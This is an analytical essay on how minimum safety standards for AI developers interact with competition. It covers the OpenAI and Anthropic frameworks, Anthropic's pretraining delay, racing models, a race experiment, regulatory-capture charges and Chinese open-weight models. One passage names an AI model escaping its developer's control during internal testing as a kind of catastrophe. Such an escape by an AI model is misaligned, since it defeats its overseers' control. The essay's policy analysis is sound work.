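From December 2027, the EU will come closest to the arrangement that backfires. A company selling hiring software will have to meet an accuracy standard, but the developer of the underlying model will have no matching duty. Any testing duties the developer has concern systemic risks, not whether the software ranks job applicants correctly.

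If the standard is stricter than what such companies already achieve, the hiring software cannot get worse. Products outside the high-risk list could still get worse, as the game did in the medical example, if developers leave accuracy to their regulated customers. In Tsoy's model, no such loss occurs. The delay makes it possible to test which prediction is right, by recording now how much accuracy work developers do for sensitive uses and checking whether it shrinks after the duties begin.

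The information that developers must already give their customers may help in the meantime. The disclosure rules don't require any level of safety, but a specialist that can compare two models' limitations can choose the better one, which gives developers a reason to keep improving.

California mostly requires developers to publish information, so neither model predicts that its rules will change safety much. A minimum safety standard for developers would reduce catastrophic risks more than Tsoy's figures for everyday accidents suggest, because business customers do little about catastrophic risks themselves and so would have little to cut back.

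Such a floor would work only if the developer's safeguards survived adaptation. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that rules for developers include some duty to limit the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They warn that developers might restrict too much, and that no developer can foresee every change. For firms that adapt models, they would start with voluntary guidance and add binding duties for those that could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a dangerous fine-tuning request. Once it has released the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can no longer prevent the change, and only rules on whoever modifies the model could govern it.

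## Competing AI developers and developers outside the rules

In Ronnen's model, a floor leads the higher-quality firm to raise its quality further because buyers will pay for it. Whether AI developers would respond the same way depends on who benefits from their safety work.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Some safety work benefits the customer. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't misreport account balances, and the usual economic models of competing firms apply fairly well here. Other safety work protects people who aren't customers. The bank gains almost nothing when a model refuses to help a stranger make a virus, and it loses a little whenever the same safeguard blocks a harmless request from its own staff.

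Developers may still profit from protecting outsiders. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that safe AI may bring some profit if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but gives no figures. As with testing, a developer also has its own value to protect. If a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that would destroy it, halving that chance is worth $250 million a year to the developer. If the same disaster would cost outsiders $1 trillion, halving the chance is worth a further $5 billion a year to them, but the developer has no financial reason to count that benefit.

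When a floor makes a rival safer in this second sense, the leader loses no selling point, so it has little reason to make its own models even safer. Unlike the leader in Garella's market, it also has little reason to cut back, because its safety was not winning customers. A careful developer can still fall behind a careless one, because safety work uses time and computing power that could make a model more capable, and customers pay for capability.

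### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written this worry into their safety frameworks. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective.

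Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 20. The last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to just above 20, though the other conditions might stop it much earlier. If the law required at least 50, neither company could legally go below that. A floor far below a leader's current safeguards can therefore limit how far the leader lowers them.

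Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the company's commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm, whatever other developers did, unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic explains in the current version that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI reacted rather negatively at first, but notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

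The current policy promises a delay in two situations, both limited to models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will hold back until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

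The first situation may be rare, since American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The second does not hold if a single competitor is careless or will not disclose its safety work. A floor that binds the weakest developer could therefore trigger Anthropic's promise, if it also produced evidence that other companies could trust. Illinois's audits will produce some of that evidence, but not evidence of whether a framework is strict enough.

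Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, though not necessarily to delay a model for it. OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival with weaker ones. On paper, then, both companies' safety efforts are strategic complements with their rivals'. Neither text is evidence of what the company would do under pressure.

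### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also slowed down without waiting for anyone. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and said that no incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

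In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it lost much less than six weeks of progress.

The delay also supported Amodei's public argument. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he presented the essay as the second part of a September call for a slowdown. A company that wants a law has a reason to show restraint first. Still, the delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes give something up for safety before its rivals do, which the promises above would not have required.

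### An experiment with a race

Researchers can randomly vary how safely a rival behaves in a game, which real companies would not allow. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people recruited online as two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more immediately, giving 2.4 units if the rival chose safe development and 2 if the rival chose unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. From the fifth round on, the game had a one in five chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds.

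The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The table gives a player's expected earnings over nine rounds under these rules, assuming that each player makes the same choice every time.

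| Maximum risk | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, unsafe development gives a player the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by copying the other, so a floor that forced the rival to be safe would make safety the player's best choice too. At 10 per cent, unsafe development would still be the best choice. The table is only a first approximation, because players who change their choices from round to round have more options than it allows.

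Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People chose unsafe about as often at 60 per cent as at 90 per cent, and a separate test of their taste for risk did not predict their choices. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most robust pattern was that people tended to copy an unsafe rival. When a player had just chosen safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe.

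The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player had chosen unsafe against a safe rival, being ahead instead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice.

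Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are associations, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. The volunteers were not running companies, and an unsafe choice threatened only the player who made it. Still, the copying is what one would expect from the companies' own clauses.

### A safety floor that leaves speed free

Gan's model of three racing labs also shows why a lab might not slow down even if it takes the danger seriously. A lab that arrives one month sooner gains about 0.25 per cent from earlier income and 2.5 per cent from better odds of winning the commercial prize for leading, or 2.75 per cent in total. Because the three labs share the danger equally, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. A lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if that month reduces the hazard by three times its gain, or about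 8.3 per cent. If the three labs decided together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent, because one of them would win the prize at any speed.

The table gives the results when full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, Gan's illustrative figure. The research share is the share of a lab's computing power used for capability research.

| Case | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
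|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06%, the other two respond | 35% for the other two | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 10% on safety, speed free | 59% | 67.5% |
| A common rule limits every lab's speed | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 81% |

In this model, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts, and the common rule extends this to 69 months. One lab acting alone achieves only 27 per cent of the common rule's reduction in risk. If Anthropic's six-week delay in training had meant arriving six weeks later than two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would have fallen only from 33.3 to 31.1 per cent.

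As in Gan's calculation for the White House accord, the labs respond to a floor on safety effort by speeding up. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. If it were a quarter more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent, so they lose about a quarter of the gain.

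Gan set how strongly the prize attracts labs so that they would put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore assumes a race and is not evidence that one exists. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent, racing still leaves it at 25 per cent, and a common rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill also would not limit the speed of AI development. Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino of Anthropic explaining that the company was still working out whether and how ideas about pacing could become legislation.

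### When firms slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each lab picks one speed and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady fraction *g* of the firms' full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

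At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks that profit at rate β. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace. Suppose the risk of disaster is λ a year whenever capability is ahead of safety, however far ahead it is. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing together is worth the risk, so the firms race.

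A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because its profit grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)α. If λ is between the two limits, a firm will pace or race to match what it expects its rival to do. If λ is above the higher limit, a firm would gain by slowing down even against a racing rival, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the results are:

| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | Safety at half of full speed | Safety at four-fifths of full speed |
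|---|---|---|
| 8% | Race | Either |
| 20% | Either | Pace |
| 40% | Pace | Pace |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a floor on safety research would help if it made safety advance faster, because racing would then bring less extra growth. Firms in this model pace themselves by safety research, so they would speed up too, as Gan's labs did in response to more safety. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that capability is harmless as long as it stays level with safety research, while in Gan's model every advance carries some risk.

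Fudenberg and Koh's result has limits too. If the risk grows steadily as capability pulls further ahead of safety, a race can remain stable even when safety advances almost at full speed. If safety is already far behind, firms may prefer to keep racing. The result also depends on the risk to the firms themselves, so a disaster that killed many people but left both companies in business would not slow them unless liability or regulation made it expensive.

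Pacing is harder when a firm can keep its newest model internal, because its rival sees a burst of speed only later. With safety at half of full speed, a yearly risk of 12 per cent and firms that discount future profits by 25 per cent a year, pacing breaks down if the secret lasts more than about eight months. At a risk of 20 per cent, pacing holds for secrets of up to about three and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR's staff, could shorten the lag. Rules that make developers disclose what they are building internally could therefore slow a race, even without setting a minimum level of safety.

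In the middle cases, both firms would rather slow down, but each must trust the other to do the same. A private agreement could solve that, but competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Felstead lists restrictions on output among the possible antitrust objections and argues that the threat of a case alone can deter cooperation. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. A legal floor would need no waiver, because the companies would be obeying a law and not an agreement among themselves.

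### When average safety misleads

Suppose the leading developers do become less careful after a safety floor is introduced. Before the floor, two leaders each have 47.5 per cent of all use and a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year. A small developer has 5 per cent of use and a 4 per cent chance. The floor cuts the small developer's chance to 1 per cent, but each leader's chance rises to 0.8 per cent.

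| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each leader's chance of a disaster | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Small developer's chance of a disaster | 4% | 1% |
| Average, weighted by use | 0.675% | 0.81% |
| Chance of at least one disaster | 5.0% | 2.6% |

Average safety gets worse by a fifth while the chance of a disaster nearly halves. The average gives the small developer little weight because few people use its model, but a failure by any one developer is enough for a disaster. If the three developers fail independently, the floor reduces the chance of at least one disaster from 5.0 per cent (1 − 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.96) to 2.6 per cent (1 − 0.992 × 0.992 × 0.99). If their failures coincided as far as possible, that chance would equal the worst developer's, which falls from 4 to 1 per cent.

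The conclusion can reverse if a leader's failure does more harm than the small developer's, perhaps because the leader's model is more capable or runs in more places. Suppose a disaster at a leader is *m* times as harmful. Expected harm is then proportional to *m* + 4 before the floor and 1.6*m* + 1 after it, so the floor increases expected harm when *m* is above 5. How far the leaders slip matters just as much. If their risk of disaster rose to 1.5 per cent, the floor would increase expected harm once *m* was above 1.5. If it rose to 2 per cent, the floor would not reduce expected harm even if all failures were equally harmful.

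If harm is proportional to use, *m* is 9.5, and expected harm rises by a fifth, as the average did. The usage-weighted average is therefore the right measure for everyday harms such as bad medical advice, which grow with the number of users, but not for a model escaping its developer's control during internal testing, which can happen before the model has any customers.

### Small developers and the charge of regulatory capture

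The small developer in the example might close instead of complying. The chance of a disaster would then be 1.6 per cent, lower than if it had stayed and met the floor. Closure had worse effects in child care, where children needed another place to go and the remaining centres were not always as good. In Gan's model, too, the risk is lower with fewer labs: 53 per cent when two labs race and 75 per cent when three do. But the model leaves out prices and customers, so it omits the usual harms of losing a competitor.

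Driving out a small developer that poses little danger is not worth the loss of competition. If its chance of causing a disaster were 0.1 per cent, its exit would lower the overall chance from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent and leave customers with two suppliers instead of three. Anthropic therefore recommends that whoever decides which developers must justify their safety should try to avoid burdening smaller ones unnecessarily.

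Critics suspect that the proposals are meant to reduce competition. David Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) favors regulating AI but opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic was on the defensive when its draft bill leaked in October, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

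A rule that benefits AI companies can also benefit everyone else, so profit alone doesn't show that a rule is regulatory capture. In Gan's model, the three labs' expected earnings are about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race, because the labs are far more likely to survive to collect them. They would have good reason to lobby for the rule, which would also cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent.

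A better test is how the rule affects its supporters and firms that pose no danger. A rule that slows its supporters too, and spares small developers of harmless models, does not look much like capture. Anthropic's published proposals partly pass this test. They exempt small companies, and Anthropic expects the lower compute threshold to affect it more than most companies. But a floor on evaluators and security would add little cost for a company that has already paid for them, while a rival that had not would have to spend money to comply. Lutz's predatory firm supported a floor for a similar reason. Congress can guard against this by setting the floor itself and by having someone other than the leading developers decide what counts as compliance.

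### Customers who leave for outside developers

A safety floor applies only to developers that a government can regulate. If it makes their models more expensive or delays their release, customers can turn to a developer outside the rules, as some parents turned to home carers when rules for child care centres tightened. In AI, the nearest alternative is often a Chinese open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own computers.

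American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees that cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among its examples. The companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. This shows that American customers will switch, but not that safety rules made them do it. The state laws mostly require publication, which costs a large developer too little to affect its prices.

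A floor that delayed American developers, by contrast, could shrink their lead over Chinese developers. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, and has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. A single 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of such a lead if Chinese developers kept going. Repeated waits could use up all of it, and customers would then have less reason to pay more for American models.

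Suppose the earlier example also includes an outside developer with a 4 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 8.8 per cent without the floor and 6.5 per cent with it. The floor still cuts the risk by more than two percentage points, because the outsider's risk exists with or without it. To cancel this benefit, the floor would have to raise the outsider's own chance from 4 to more than 6.3 per cent. That could happen if new customers gave the outsider the money to build much more capable models without matching safeguards. For harms that grow with use, each customer who switches to the outsider adds to the harm directly, so a smaller shift could cancel the benefit.

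Open publication could also slow a race. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-weight releases fall far short of this because they come after a delay, which gives the publisher a head start, and the company usually keeps some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without slowing down.

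House committee chairs and AI developers want different remedies for competitors outside the rules. The House report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. That would move some customers back to models covered by American rules, but it would not make the Chinese models safer for their other users. An agreement between governments could, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, each country would slow down only if it could see what the other was building, which neither country's laws can arrange alone.
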